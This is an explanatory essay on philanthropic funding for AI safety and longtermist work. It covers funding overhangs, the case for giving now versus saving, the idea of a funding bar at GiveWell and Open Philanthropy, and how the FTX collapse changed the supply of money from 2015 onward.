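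Suppose the donor whose saved dollar was worth 0.36 keeps all their savings in shares of AI companies, and money becomes scarce only if those shares fall by 80%. In the 40% of cases where money is scarce, the saved dollar has shrunk to 20 cents. In the other 60%, it has grown to $1.80, which keeps the average return at 5% a year, but each dollar then does only 0.05 units of good. With s still at 0.73, the saved dollar is worth about 0.10. That is still twice the value of spending it immediately, but the gain from waiting has fallen from 0.31 to about 0.05. The donor could recover the lost gain by holding something unrelated to AI with the same average return.

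This kind of correlation is a current concern in AI safety. The Next Web's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) notes that the next large donations are expected to come from shares in the companies whose systems the grantees examine. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely those companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on a draft reported a 10% estimate from the AI model Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen also suspects that older funders such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI.

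Money might not be especially valuable after a crash. Another of Chen's commenters wondered whether funding would be worth much less then, presumably because dangerous AI would be further off. The Next Web takes the opposite view, that the budget for auditing AI would shrink just as the case for auditing it grew stronger. Either could be right, depending on why shares fell. Safety work would become less urgent if AI had stopped improving, but not if the cause was a terrible accident, or competition that wiped out profits while the systems kept getting better.

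### The case for patience

People who give to other causes also have to choose between giving now and giving later, and the economist Philip Trammell has made the best-known case for waiting. Waiting is attractive because invested money compounds. At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $125,000 in one century and $17 million in two, according to 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'*.

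Growth alone doesn't show that waiting is better, since the world may get richer and the remaining problems harder to solve. The argument also depends on most people's preference for a benefit today over an equal benefit later just because it is sooner, which economists call pure time preference. Part of the interest that savers earn compensates them for waiting. A donor who cares equally about people at all times earns the same interest but doesn't mind the delay. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, concludes that such a donor should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

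The value of spending now also depends on other donors' plans. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models donors who fund the same public good but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, patient donors spend nothing in the early years and impatient donors spend nothing later, and each group's choice makes sense given the other's. If impatient donors are already funding this year's work, a patient donor who pays for some of it mostly frees up money that the impatient donors will soon spend anyway. The patient donor does better to wait until that money has run out. Impatient donors gain an advantage from moving first, since they can spend everything on the years they care about and leave the later years to the patient donors.

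This complicates Cotton-Barratt's point about freeing another donor's money. The freed dollar is worth as much as a saved dollar only if the other donor also saves it or spends it equally well.

Some objections to patient philanthropy apply to AI safety better than others. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines someone with $10 billion who can either invest it for a century or give it to poor people now. The recipients could invest the money in the same index fund and earn the same 7% a year, which would turn it into about $8.7 trillion, so the donor should not decide for them. A defender of patience can reply that the recipients may care less about their distant descendants than an impartial donor does. In any case, the objection has little force for AI safety, because a lower risk of extinction would benefit everyone alive and everyone yet to be born,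 and there is no way to give them the money and let them choose. Bouchard's other points apply better. A foundation may not exist by the time it is supposed to spend, and the opportunities it was waiting for may turn out worse than today's.

Saving can also turn into a habit. MacAskill, in *When should an effective altruist donate*, notes that people consider it common sense for foundations and universities to spend close to the legal minimum of 5% of their endowments a year. An endowment that earns 5% a year and pays out only its earnings never shrinks. If the next ten years are the ones that matter, it will pay out a sum equal to half its original value in that time and still hold the full original amount at the end. *we need unhobbled donors* reports that the Future of Life Institute held several hundred million dollars and paid out about $30 million in 2025.

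For individuals the danger is more often weakness of will. Someone who means to give at sixty may prefer a bigger house when the time comes. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of MacAskill's paper mentions donor-advised funds as a way to guard against this. Money paid into one is irrevocably committed to charity, so the donor can't later spend it on themselves. But the donor can wait indefinitely to choose which charity gets it, so the money may never be used.

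*Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* traces a simple rule for how quickly to spend a fund back to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928. The rule applies when the good done each year rises with the logarithm of spending, so that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. The best plan is then to spend a fixed fraction of the remaining money each year, equal to the discount rate, which here is the yearly chance that the money becomes worthless. If that chance is 10%, the donor spends 10% a year, whatever the interest rate. But the rule also assumes that opportunities are equally good every year. In an overhang, current opportunities are unusually poor, so a donor should now spend less than the rule gives, and more once people are available to hire.

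### If there isn't much time

A donor can't wait for the overhang to end if advanced AI arrives first. Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, built a toy model of this. In it, donors start with a fixed sum, and at some unknown date somebody develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. Everyone dies unless donors have paid for enough safety research by then, and nobody knows how much is enough. Donors spend any money left afterwards on other good things.

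Shorter timelines led to faster spending in the model, though the rates were surprisingly low. With a median date for AGI a century away, the best plan was to spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. With a median around 2050, spending peaked at about 3% a year. Even with a median only ten years away, the best plan was to spend 5% a year for the first decade.

Those low rates depend heavily on the assumption that donors value having money left over after AGI, and so accept a slightly higher risk of extinction in exchange for it. William Kiely objected in the comments that an altruist should simply maximise the chance of a good outcome, since leftover money would hardly matter next to survival. Dickens had done this in an earlier version of the model and found much faster spending. Under some conditions, donors spent all their remaining money at a single point in time. Kiely's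 objection seems right for anyone who accepts the usual longtermist reasons for caring about extinction.

Another assumption is that money can be turned into research instantly and at any scale, which isn't possible in an overhang. A commenter called Alex HT raised this, and Dickens tried a model in which labour is the scarce resource and can be used either for research or for bringing in more people. With 1% of the necessary labour available at the start and a return of 20% a year on recruiting and training, the best plan was to only build up the workforce until 2050. Dickens wasn't sure the model was right, but it's plausible that when people are scarce and time allows, spending money on finding and training them can be a better form of saving than buying shares.

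By 2026, the possibility of very fast AI progress had also become an argument for saving. William MacAskill and Tom Davidson make this argument in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a July 2026 podcast from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that large donors should hold most of their money until the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. They think investments could grow 10 to 100 times by then. AI workers that can truly replace human ones would also remove the hiring bottleneck, so donors could buy as much research as they could afford. If they are right, a funding overhang could end suddenly. In the saved-dollar formula, a tenfold return alone would make up for an s as low as 10%, even if a dollar did no more good later than it does today.

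Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, replies that other donors' money will grow too, because many people who plan to give to AI safety already own shares in AI companies. A donor with $1 billion might account for half of all the relevant giving this year. If the donor waits until that money has grown to $10 billion, the others may be giving $1 trillion a year, and the donor's share would fall from 50% to 1%. The example assumes that a gift's effect depends only on its share of the total, so that ten times as much money from everyone would achieve nothing extra. That assumption is too strong if AI workers let donors turn money into research at any scale. If they don't, MacAskill's case has a serious flaw, because the return on the donor's shares and the fall in the value of a donated dollar have the same cause.

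Carol N also argues that giving now creates better opportunities later, since new organisations need years to work out what to do and to earn trust, and donors need practice. MacAskill partly accepts this, and thinks that spending that lets donors give more effectively at the crucial time will often look best. He worries that the whole argument might fail if learning to give well takes real-world experience that no amount of AI labour can speed up. Both hosts think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, because someone with $10,000 can usually find something worth funding with all of it, unlike someone with $10 billion.

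The two sides are closer than the title of the reply suggests. Carol N reports that MacAskill's draft has a large donor spending about 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and proposes 30 to 50% instead. Both plans keep at least half of the money until after 2029. Mowshowitz disagrees with both and, in a passage quoted under Carol N's post, calls MacAskill's position "bonkers". He tells anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon to spend their philanthropic money as fast as possible, on the grounds that afterwards humanity will either have lost or be winning and have plenty of money. In terms of the formula, he thinks both s and V will be tiny. Carol N attributes the gap to different views of what is at stake. MacAskill believes that futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are, so money could still influence a great deal.

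Some work has to start early, however much money arrives later. Denkenberger, a commenter on Carol N's post, gives the examples of growing plants under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories, which take years. Denkenberger expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to rise sharply as AGI approaches, so money that arrives in the middle of an intelligence explosion may be too late for this kind of preparation.

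## How the term is misread, and the case for speaking of a funding bar

Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguished the immediate value of money from its overall value in a debate about the term "funding overhang". In July 2022, Benjamin Todd argued in *Let's stop saying funding overhang* that people should drop the term. Technology shares and cryptocurrencies had fallen that year, and people who had heard about an overhang in 2021 were asking what had happened to it. Todd objected that the term implies there is a correct amount of money, so that a field could have too little or too much. He thinks no such amount exists, because more money is always useful, although each extra dollar does less good than the one before. He objected similarly to "funding gap" and "funding-constrained" when people use them as if a field either were short of money or weren't.

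### Ranking projects until the money runs out

Todd prefers to talk about the funding bar, which is the cost-effectiveness of the least effective grant a funder is willing to make. Ideally, donors would list every opportunity they will meet over the coming decades and rank them by how much good each does per dollar. They would then set aside money for each in order, starting with the best, until they had allocated everything. The last project to get money sets the bar. Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, had described the same procedure a few days earlier as the ideal behind Open Philanthropy's spending.

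Suppose there are only five projects:

| Project | Cost | Good per $1 million | Total cost so far | Funded with $10 million? | Funded with $14 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 million | 20 | $2 million | Yes | Yes |
| B | $3 million | 12 | $5 million | Yes | Yes |
| C | $5 million | 8 | $10 million | Yes | Yes |
| D | $4 million | 5 | $14 million | No | Yes |
| E | $6 million | 2 | $20 million | No | No |

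With $10 million, donors can pay for A, B and C, and the bar is 8. With $14 million, they can also pay for D, and the bar falls to 5. The extra $4 million does 20 units of good, half as much as the $2 million that went to A. Neither budget is the correct one. D is worth doing, but donors with $10 million turn it down because their money does more good elsewhere.

The bar also moves when the list of projects changes. If somebody proposes a sixth project that costs $5 million and does 9 units of good per million, donors with $10 million should fund it instead of C. The bar then rises from 8 to 9, although the donors have the same amount of money as before.

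Some projects on the list may be years away. If C can't start until 2035, donors should keep money for it and still refuse D today. They can keep less than the full cost, because at a return of 7% a year, about $510,000 now will pay for a $1 million grant in ten years. Berger and Favaloro imagined a list covering fifty years, because their main donors want to give away their wealth within their lifetimes. Nobody can write such a list, so they ran a rough simulation. For the money set aside for work like GiveWell's, it suggested spending about 8 to 10% of what remained each year.

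A funder with several causes can apply one bar to all of them. If the last dollar does 5 units of good in one cause and 10 in another, moving a dollar from the first to the second does 5 more units of good. Coefficient Giving expected its 2026 funding for GiveWell to bring GiveWell's least effective grants roughly level with Coefficient Giving's own bar.

### How far the bar has moved

GiveWell's bar is the easiest to measure. GiveWell recommends global health charities and compares them with giving cash to very poor people. By Todd's figures, its marginal charity did about 10 times as much good per dollar as cash around 2015, 7 times in 2021 and 8 times in 2022. He thought the bar for longtermist work had moved in the same directions but further, perhaps from 10 units down to 2 and then back up to 3. These units are arbitrary and the numbers are a guess.

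GiveWell's own account of 2022 shows a larger jump in its bar. In GiveWell (2022), published five days before Todd's post, it expected to raise the bar from 6 times cash to 10. It had found about $750 million of possible grants at 6 times cash or better but expected to receive only $500 million to $600 million. Six months earlier, it had more money than it could spend above its bar. The bar was 10 later that year, according to GiveWell's *Changes to our top charity criteria, and a new giving option*. A staff member conceded in the comments on the July announcement that the level had been somewhat arbitrary. That supports Todd, because GiveWell could have removed its surplus at any time by lowering the bar.

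Comparisons over longer periods are risky because the estimated value of cash transfers can change. GiveDirectly (2024), the charity that hands out the cash, reports that GiveWell raised its estimate of the good these transfers do by a factor of three to four. A programme once rated at 10 times cash would now be rated at only about 3 times cash, even if it were just as effective as before.

Todd thinks a twofold change in the bar rarely alters a decision, because other uncertainties are so large. Consider someone choosing in 2015 between a job in longtermist work and a better-paid job that would let them donate. Suppose their donations would do three times as much good as their longtermist work. If the bar then falls from 10 to 2, as in Todd's guess, the donations do only 0.6 times as much good, and this person should move to the longtermist job. When the bar recovers to 3, the ratio rises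 to 0.9, which isn't enough to justify changing back. The original estimate of three times could also easily be wrong by a factor of several. This is why Todd thought the fivefold fall since 2015 had been worth announcing and the partial recovery in 2022 hardly mattered. *Preparing for a Flush Future* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that doubling the money in a cause might halve the value of the marginal opportunity. By that rule, the money would have to grow fivefold to lower the bar as much as Todd thinks it fell.

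But a small change in the bar can decide whether a project near it gets funded. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that the organization lowered its bar from 8 times its benchmark to 6 early in the year, and estimates that this may lead to about $90 million in grants it wouldn't otherwise have made. A charity rated at 7 times the benchmark could get money only after that change. GiveWell was still asking for donations, because it expected to find more good projects than it could pay for. A funder can consistently say that its bar has fallen and that it needs more money, whereas saying that it has a smaller shortage might make a donor think the problem was nearly over.

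Speaking of a bar also keeps people from confusing the marginal grant with the average one. In 2025, GiveWell generally considered grants that would do at least 8 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, while its average dollar did 16 times as much. Someone who judged the next dollar by the average would overestimate its value by about a factor of two.

### What the bar leaves out

Cotton-Barratt replied in the comments on Todd's post that talking about the bar can't replace talking about an overhang, because people also need a way to say that some work is barely funding-constrained. He thought longtermist work had been firmly in an overhang for three years, even while the bar moved a little. He agreed that there is a large grey area between an overhang and a balance, but thought it still made sense to ask which side a field was on.

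An example from Berger and Favaloro shows why this dispute matters, although they weren't writing about it. They compare a grant's benefit with that of giving the same money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A charity that distributes malaria nets might do 1,100 times as much good with its first $10 million and 1,000 times as much with its second, because it can keep buying nets and would only have to move on to a slightly less malarial district. A charity that researches malaria treatments might do 2,000 times as much good with its first $10 million but only 500 times as much with its second, because there may not be enough specialists to hire.

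If the bar is 1,000, a funder pays for everything except the second $10 million of research. That is all a donor needs to know. But somebody deciding whether to train as a malaria researcher can't learn from the bar that specialists are scarce, which the word "overhang" conveys at once. However, someone who hears that malaria research has an overhang may conclude that more money would be useless there, when it would still do 500 times as much good as giving it to someone earning $50,000.

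Matt Boyd raised a different difficulty in the same comments, using the example of New Zealand's medicines agency, which ranks drugs by cost-effectiveness and funds them from the top until its budget runs out. Boyd suggested calling it an overhang if the agency had funded everything on the list and still had money left. Todd answered that such a list never ends, because what counts as "worthwhile" is arbitrary. After funding everything that does 10 units of good per dollar, a funder can move on to things that do 1 unit, then 0.1, and so on. Boyd accepted this in theory, but said that in practice the list holds only the projects that somebody has analysed, so once those are funded, the sensible next step is to pay for more analysis.

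Boyd seems right about the practice. Todd's ranking assumes that somebody has already found and assessed every project, which is far from true in longtermist work. The bar is also hardest to measure there. GiveWell can count deaths from malaria, whereas Todd's 10, 2 and 3 are not based on measurements, though employers do at least know how long their posts have been empty.

Todd allowed that "overhang" could describe a case where sudden new money has pushed the bar down, or where skills that complement money have become much more valuable. After Cotton-Barratt's reply, he edited the post to suggest saying that a field has become "less funding constrained". He thought it would be even better to add what the field is short of instead. This wording is clumsier than "overhang", but it gives both the donor and the student the information they need.

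### What people took the word to mean

The most common misreading is that money has become useless. Freeman (2022), in *We’re still (extremely) funding constrained*, complained of repeatedly seeing the message that donations weren't needed or didn't count. Luke Freeman was then head of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. Donors can save money for later, but even money that they insist on spending now can be put to good use. Todd (2021), in *Despite billions of extra funding*, gave the example of CEPI, a $3.5 billion programme to develop vaccines against the next pandemic, which he thought could easily use another $1 billion. He guessed that large-scale opportunities like this were 10 to 100 times less effective than the best longtermist grants, but still very good.

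Others concluded that grants were easy to get. jenn (2025), in *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, recalled that people in 2022 had thought of grants as easy money. Yet MacAskill (2022), in *EA and the current funding situation*, had stressed in May of that year that the bar was still high, and Todd wrote in July that getting funding had never been easy. An overhang exists because too few proposals clear the bar, so a funder can have plenty of money and still reject most proposals. A grantmaker who posts as lukeprog, in *lukeprog's quick takes*, said that millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for one kind of policy group working on catastrophic risks from AI, but that years of searching had turned up only a few groups that seemed good enough. Applicants can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a rejected project isn't worth doing. Freeman pointed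 out that such a project may be worthwhile but just below the current bar, like project D in the table.

A similar belief, that the field will hire anyone who is willing, ignores the hiring bar, as Max Clarke had pointed out under *What I mean by "funding overhang"*. Freeman worried about people who believed it, applied for a job and didn't get one. If they think there is plenty of money and still can't find work, they may decide that the field has no use for them. But some organisations are short of money and might have hired them with a bigger budget. Applicants can rarely tell from a rejection letter whether they fell below the hiring bar or the organisation lacked the money to hire them.

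People also assume that a rich field has no underfunded organisations. *We need more nuance regarding funding gaps* (2022), which draws on experience with new charities at the incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, reports that some strong charities got nothing in areas that everyone considered flooded with money. One reason is size. GiveWell typically looked for organisations that could absorb $10 million or more a year, because investigating ten charities that can each use $1 million takes ten times as much work as investigating one that can use $10 million. That is sensible for GiveWell, but a donor who sees that it hasn't funded a small charity may wrongly conclude that the charity wasn't good enough. The number of funders also matters. One funder with $10 million will make different choices from ten funders with $1 million each, even if they share the same aims. In a field with one dominant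 funder, a charity that this funder misjudges has no comparable funder to apply to.

### The argument about small donors

By November 2021, Todd put the money committed to effective altruism at about $50 billion, and he had seen several people wonder whether their donations still did any good. He replied with the example of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, to which Open Philanthropy had recently given $11 million. If a small donor adds $1,000, the centre may end up with $1,000 more, which does about as much good as the last $1,000 from Open Philanthropy. Or Open Philanthropy may give $1,000 less next time and spend it on something else, which effective altruists call "funging", from "fungible". Either way, the small donor does roughly as much good as Open Philanthropy's marginal grant, and only needs to look through its list of grants.

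Todd also cited Carl Shulman's argument about donor lotteries, in which many people pool their donations and one of them, drawn at random, decides where the whole pot goes. Someone who puts $1,000 into a $1 million pot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of directing all of it. If large donors could do more good per dollar, small donors could get the same advantage by entering a lottery.

A pseudonymous blogger called AppliedDivinityStudies disagreed, arguing that donors should assume Open Philanthropy has already funded any good project, and then ask why the project needs more. The blogger also doubted that funging does much good. If Open Philanthropy spends a fixed sum each year, $1,000 freed by another donor goes to its next-best project. But if it funds everything above a fixed threshold, or everything it has time to evaluate, the $1,000 stays unspent. Todd had estimated that effective altruists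 were giving away only about 1% of their available money a year, which doesn't suggest a tight yearly budget. Small donors can't settle the matter by asking, because a large funder that wants others to keep giving has a reason not to reveal that it would fill the gap itself.

Todd replied that Open Philanthropy does use a threshold, but not a fixed one. When more money arrives, large donors lower their bar a little, though this may take years. He illustrated this with invented figures. Suppose the first $1 billion spent on longtermist work does 1,000 units of good per dollar, the next $10 billion does 100, and the $100 billion after that does 10. Large donors with $10 billion can pay for the whole first tranche and most of the second, so their bar is 100. If small donors bring another $1 million, their money also does 100 units per dollar. That is less than the average of 190 for the first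 $10 billion, but the same as the large donors' last dollar. If another billionaire brings $10 billion instead, that money does only 19 units per dollar on average, because most of it falls into the third tranche.

The sharpest objection came from a commenter on Todd's original post, who doubted that returns fall so smoothly. A research group that spends nearly all its money on salaries may already have hired everyone it considers worth hiring, so the next $1,000 could do far less good than the last. Todd answered that an organisation can almost always find a use for 1% more money, and that the relevant margin is in any case the whole community's, where returns fall smoothly. The commenter accepted this for global health but expected a much steeper drop elsewhere, and thought that in AI safety the drop could affect the whole field at once.

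The commenter was describing a funding overhang, and is probably right about the immediate value of money in such a field. Todd's case is about overall value, and it still holds because Open Philanthropy's donors intend to give away virtually all their wealth and will eventually spend the freed $1,000. But his argument shows only that a small donor can do about as well as Open Philanthropy at the margin. If Open Philanthropy is holding its money for better opportunities that never come, a small donor who does as well has still done poorly. Todd had said that Open Philanthropy was passing over projects like CEPI because it expected to find others 10 to 100 times better in the coming years. Another critic found that hard to believe for AI, where private research spending had been growing by 27% a year and safety work was already falling behind.

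The two sides gave similar practical advice. Both thought many people could do more good through direct work than by earning to give, and both advised small donors to look for people and projects that large funders would miss. AppliedDivinityStudies went further and recommended funding "weird" things that might embarrass a foundation. A grantmaker at Effective Altruism Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund, replied that they knew of no application it had rejected for being weird.

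Todd also valued small donors because they can save money as insurance in case the large donors disappear, a reason that looks better in hindsight. A commenter had calculated that it would take about 70,000 people on average earnings, each giving 10% of their income, to match the $24 billion that Sam Bankman-Fried had pledged. When FTX collapsed a year later, his fortune vanished within a week, which would not have happened to savings held by 70,000 separate people.

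### The criticism of 80,000 Hours

A week after Todd's 2022 post appeared, Vaidehi Agarwalla commented that it fitted a pattern. 80,000 Hours would publish an engaging article for a wide audience about a simple idea, sometimes with advice that suited only a few readers. Later it would publish another saying that people had taken the idea too far, often without acknowledging its own part in that. Agarwalla's examples were earning to give, management consulting as a first career, talent gaps, and now the funding overhang, which 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing* had helped to spread.

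Todd partly agreed and said he would like to get better at predicting misunderstandings, though he found it hard. He thought he had been open about his own role, particularly in the other three cases, and added a link to the 2021 article. He also pointed out that 80,000 Hours had never retracted the large majority of its main positions. He asked whether it would be better to post half as often and check each article more carefully, or to keep publishing and correct misunderstandings as they arose.

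He thought "earning to give" was the most damaging of the four, and didn't think anyone had taken the wrong career because of the word "overhang". That may be so, but a slogan can also affect fundraising. In November 2021, someone from a small organisation had thanked him in the comments on *Despite billions of extra funding* for correcting the idea that effective altruism had "loads of money". That idea had made fundraising harder for groups like theirs, because potential donors assumed their money wasn't needed. The organisations that Open Philanthropy already funded in full had noticed no difference.

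## How the supply of money rose and fell from 2015 to early 2025

In July 2022, Owen Cotton-Barratt expected the funding overhang in longtermist work to end eventually. Four months later, one of the field's two largest donors went bankrupt. The years before and after the bankruptcy show how suddenly an overhang can shrink and what happens to saved money when it does.

### What Todd counted in 2021

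Benjamin Todd reached his 2021 figure of $46 billion by adding up the fortunes of people who had already committed to giving. He mostly didn't allow for the chance that they would change their minds, and he left out donors who might join later. He did much of this off the top of his head and didn't check the results with the donors. His guess for 2015 was about $10 billion.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated the number of people from the movement's own 2019 survey, which asked respondents how engaged they were on a scale from 1 to 5. It put about 6,500 people at level 3 or above, with a 90% confidence interval of 4,700 to 10,000, and about 2,300 at level 4 or 5. Repeating the method with the 2020 survey gave growth of 14%, which brought the larger group to 7,400. Todd still saw a reasonable chance that the group hadn't grown at all in 2020. But people often first fill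 in the survey years after hearing about the movement, so the method misses many recent arrivals.

| | 2015 | Latest figure in 2021 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed wealth | $10 billion | $46 billion | 37% |
| Money given away each year | $160 million | $420 million | 21% |
| Active members | No estimate | 7,400 | 10–20% in 2018–2020, faster before |

Giving grew about as fast as the number of people, but wealth grew much faster. Most of the growth in the overhang was therefore money that nobody had yet tried to spend.

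Todd illustrated the change with partly invented numbers. Suppose that in 2015 the movement had 2,500 people, and donors wanted to employ 30% of them at $100,000 each. That would cost $75 million a year. Donors with $10 billion could give away a cautious 2%, or $200 million, every year forever, which leaves a surplus of $125 million. With 7,500 people and $50 billion in 2021, wages would cost $225 million and donors could give $1 billion, so the surplus is $775 million. If money had only tripled, as the number of people did, the surplus would still have tripled. The $1 billion is hypothetical, and donors were actually giving less than half of that across all causes, including global health.

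Good Ventures and the founders of FTX accounted for about $39 billion of the $46 billion, and FTX hadn't existed in 2015. Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a market crash or if a competitor displaced it. He added that owners of such large stakes might crash the price by trying to sell a significant part. Suppose a founder has $10 billion in shares, and investors trade $20 million of them a day. If the founder limits sales to a tenth of that amount, selling everything takes 5,000 trading days, or about twenty years. In 2021, FTX's founders were giving away only millions of dollars a year.

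Todd therefore advised smaller donors to put their savings in assets that would not rise and fall with Facebook, FTX and cryptocurrencies. He thought a crash in technology shares and cryptocurrencies was fairly likely in the short term, and that it would make money somewhat scarcer relative to people.

### The peak in 2022

By the spring of 2022, the estimates were higher still. In *EA and the current funding situation*, William MacAskill put Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion and calculated that effective altruists would have to give away about $2 billion a year just to spend the returns on their wealth. He guessed that the FTX Future Fund might give away $300 million that year, $1.2 billion less than the yearly return on the fortunes of Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang, another FTX founder. At MacAskill's assumed return of 5%, these figures imply that effective altruists had about $40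 billion, of which Bankman-Fried and Wang held about $30 billion.

MacAskill noted that cryptocurrency fortunes are volatile and that funding could fall a lot if FTX crashed. Even so, he expected funding to be considerably larger in future, and didn't think FTX's success was a one-off fluke. He wanted people to care less about frugality and to start projects that could absorb a lot of money. He thought the movement should prepare especially for scenarios in which its wealth grew, because it could do more good in them. He also thought that building organisations able to use large sums would keep options open, since donors could later decide not to fund them. That is true for donors, but people who left careers to work at those organisations may not be able to reverse their decision as easily.

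The Future Fund was the main attempt to spend at this scale. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) invited applications that February in *Announcing the Future Fund*. A commenter asked what the fund would add, since Open Philanthropy seemed to have more money than projects. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, hoped that an open call and a regranting programme would start projects that wouldn't otherwise have existed. Regranting meant giving more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to pass on to projects they knew about.

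By the end of June, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which $20 million went to work on AI, according to FTX Future Fund (2022). (The Forum's later entry gives only about $100 million in grants for the whole period up to the collapse, perhaps because it leaves out investments.) The open call drew more than 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted 4% of them. Few applications came from the outside entrepreneurs it had hoped to attract, and it was disappointed by how few people started projects that could grow to use very large sums. More than half of the regrantors had given away nothing by mid-June. One would expect these results in a funding overhang, although four months is a short time to find a project and a person to run it.

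The fund did bring in some new people. It made more than thirty grants, from $1,450 to $175,000, for developing talent and changing careers. One law student who had to decide quickly between a law firm job and biosecurity policy work chose biosecurity after the fund approved a grant within 24 hours.

Buck Shlegeris helped choose grants for the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which pays for work that builds the movement. In 2021, Shlegeris guessed that a new donor with $100 billion might raise the total value of longtermist work by 20%. This assumed that donors would find "crazy new types of spending", and Shlegeris thought that doing more of the same would add much less. Another participant in the discussion suggested buying a majority of the shares in an AI company, or spending tens of billions on computing power when few others would. Shlegeris already knew donors who would fund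 almost any project Shlegeris recommended, so more donations to the fund did little to help good projects get money. The main question about a grant was usually whether it might do damage, and only rarely whether it was worth the cost.

A further comment put the same intuition into a formula:

value of longtermist work = funding^0.2 × talent^0.6

Doubling the funding raises the value of the work by about 15% (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15), while doubling the talent raises it by 52%. The exponents are guesses, but if they are right, losing half the funding should reduce the value by only about 13%. That assumes donors quickly move the remaining money to wherever it does most good. The 13% also applies to the field as a whole, and a researcher whose only funder goes bankrupt loses a much larger share of their income.

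### Unpaid grants and returned money

When FTX failed in November 2022, grantees lost money that the Future Fund had promised them. Those who had already received their grants could also have to return money, because American bankruptcy law lets the people winding up a company reclaim some of the payments it made before it failed (a "clawback"). Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, settled by paying back $26,786,503, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to its *EV updates*.

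*FTX Examiner Report*, a 2024 post by Molly from Open Philanthropy's legal team, relays that the bankruptcy estate had collected about $70 million from more than fifty nonprofits without suing any of them. Many people and groups with grants under $50,000 had received letters asking for the money back. The two-year deadline for new claims passed in November 2024 (Molly, *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired*, 2024). Until then, grantees who had already spent the money couldn't be sure that the matter was closed.

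Some organisations had taken FTX's money partly to help other projects. Someone at Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, commented on the resignation letter from Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues on the Future Fund team. The commenter said Lightcone had preferred a grant from Bankman-Fried partly because this would leave Open Philanthropy and others with more to spend elsewhere. This reasoning, like Todd's argument about freeing another donor's money, works if a dollar is equally useful whichever funder it comes from, but FTX's grants carried a risk that the bankruptcy estate would try to reclaim them.

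### Open Philanthropy raises its bar

Open Philanthropy had no investments in FTX, but its available capital had fallen with the markets, particularly with Meta's shares, and it now had to consider many projects that FTX would have funded. That November it paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out how far to raise its bar for grants. Holden Karnofsky, who led its longtermist work, still expected it to spend billions of dollars over the coming decades. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees affected by FTX's collapse but judged them by its usual standard.

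Commenters disagreed about the pause. One thought Open Philanthropy should spend much more over the next year, because it had long complained of a shortage of good projects ready to start, and now there were projects that people it trusted had already vetted, some of which were running. Another argued that the people, ideas and vetting remained, so an extra dollar should be unusually valuable. Others replied that some of FTX's grants had never been good enough, and that giving people a few months of pay while they found other work might be kinder than continuing to fund weak projects.

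A related argument was that if a funder expects its bar to be lower next year, it should lower the bar now, because otherwise it will reject projects that are better than ones it will fund later. Likewise, if it expects the bar to rise, it should raise it now. By this logic, only surprises should move the bar. FTX's failure was a surprise, so a higher bar made sense even for a funder that had planned perfectly.

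The pause ended around the turn of the year. To set the new bar, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all its longtermist grants from the previous eighteen months, along with some that FTX's funders had made, by comparing pairs of grants and asking which it would make if it could make only one. It then divided the list into tiers and decided to fund anything as good as the first four, and to fund the fifth under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. About 40% of its own longtermist spending over those eighteen months would have qualified unconditionally, and about 70% would have qualified if the fifth tier is included. Karnofsky's middle estimate of the share that would have qualified was 55%.

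In theory, Karnofsky would have preferred a bar based on value, set by ranking present and future grants together, as in Todd's ideal. Several people had tried to calculate the value of grants directly, but he didn't trust the results enough to act on them. Open Philanthropy instead chose a reasonable rate of spending and worked out which grants that would cover. It could roughly double this rate before it would be on course to run out of money within about twenty years. At a real return of 5%, spending about 8% of the starting capital every year uses it all up in twenty years, while spending 5.5% makes it last fifty.

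The two methods respond differently to a sudden shortage. Suppose the worst grant a funder ever expects to make does 5 units of good per dollar, and another donor's collapse leaves $200 million of projects that do 7. A funder whose bar is based on value pays for all of them this year, and its bar rises slightly because less will be left for later. If the bar is instead based on a fixed yearly budget, the funder pays for only the best few. Open Philanthropy was less rigid than this, since it expected its longtermist spending to stay level or rise. But the example shows why money saved for decades may not do much to relieve a shortage that lasts a year or two.

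Open Philanthropy attributed its higher bar to growth in the number of good projects as well as to the loss of other money, so the change doesn't mean that longtermist work shrank. Its critics mostly wanted to know where the bar now was. Grantees didn't learn which tier they were in, and several organisations offered to have their own tiers published.

### What the Long-Term Future Fund turned down

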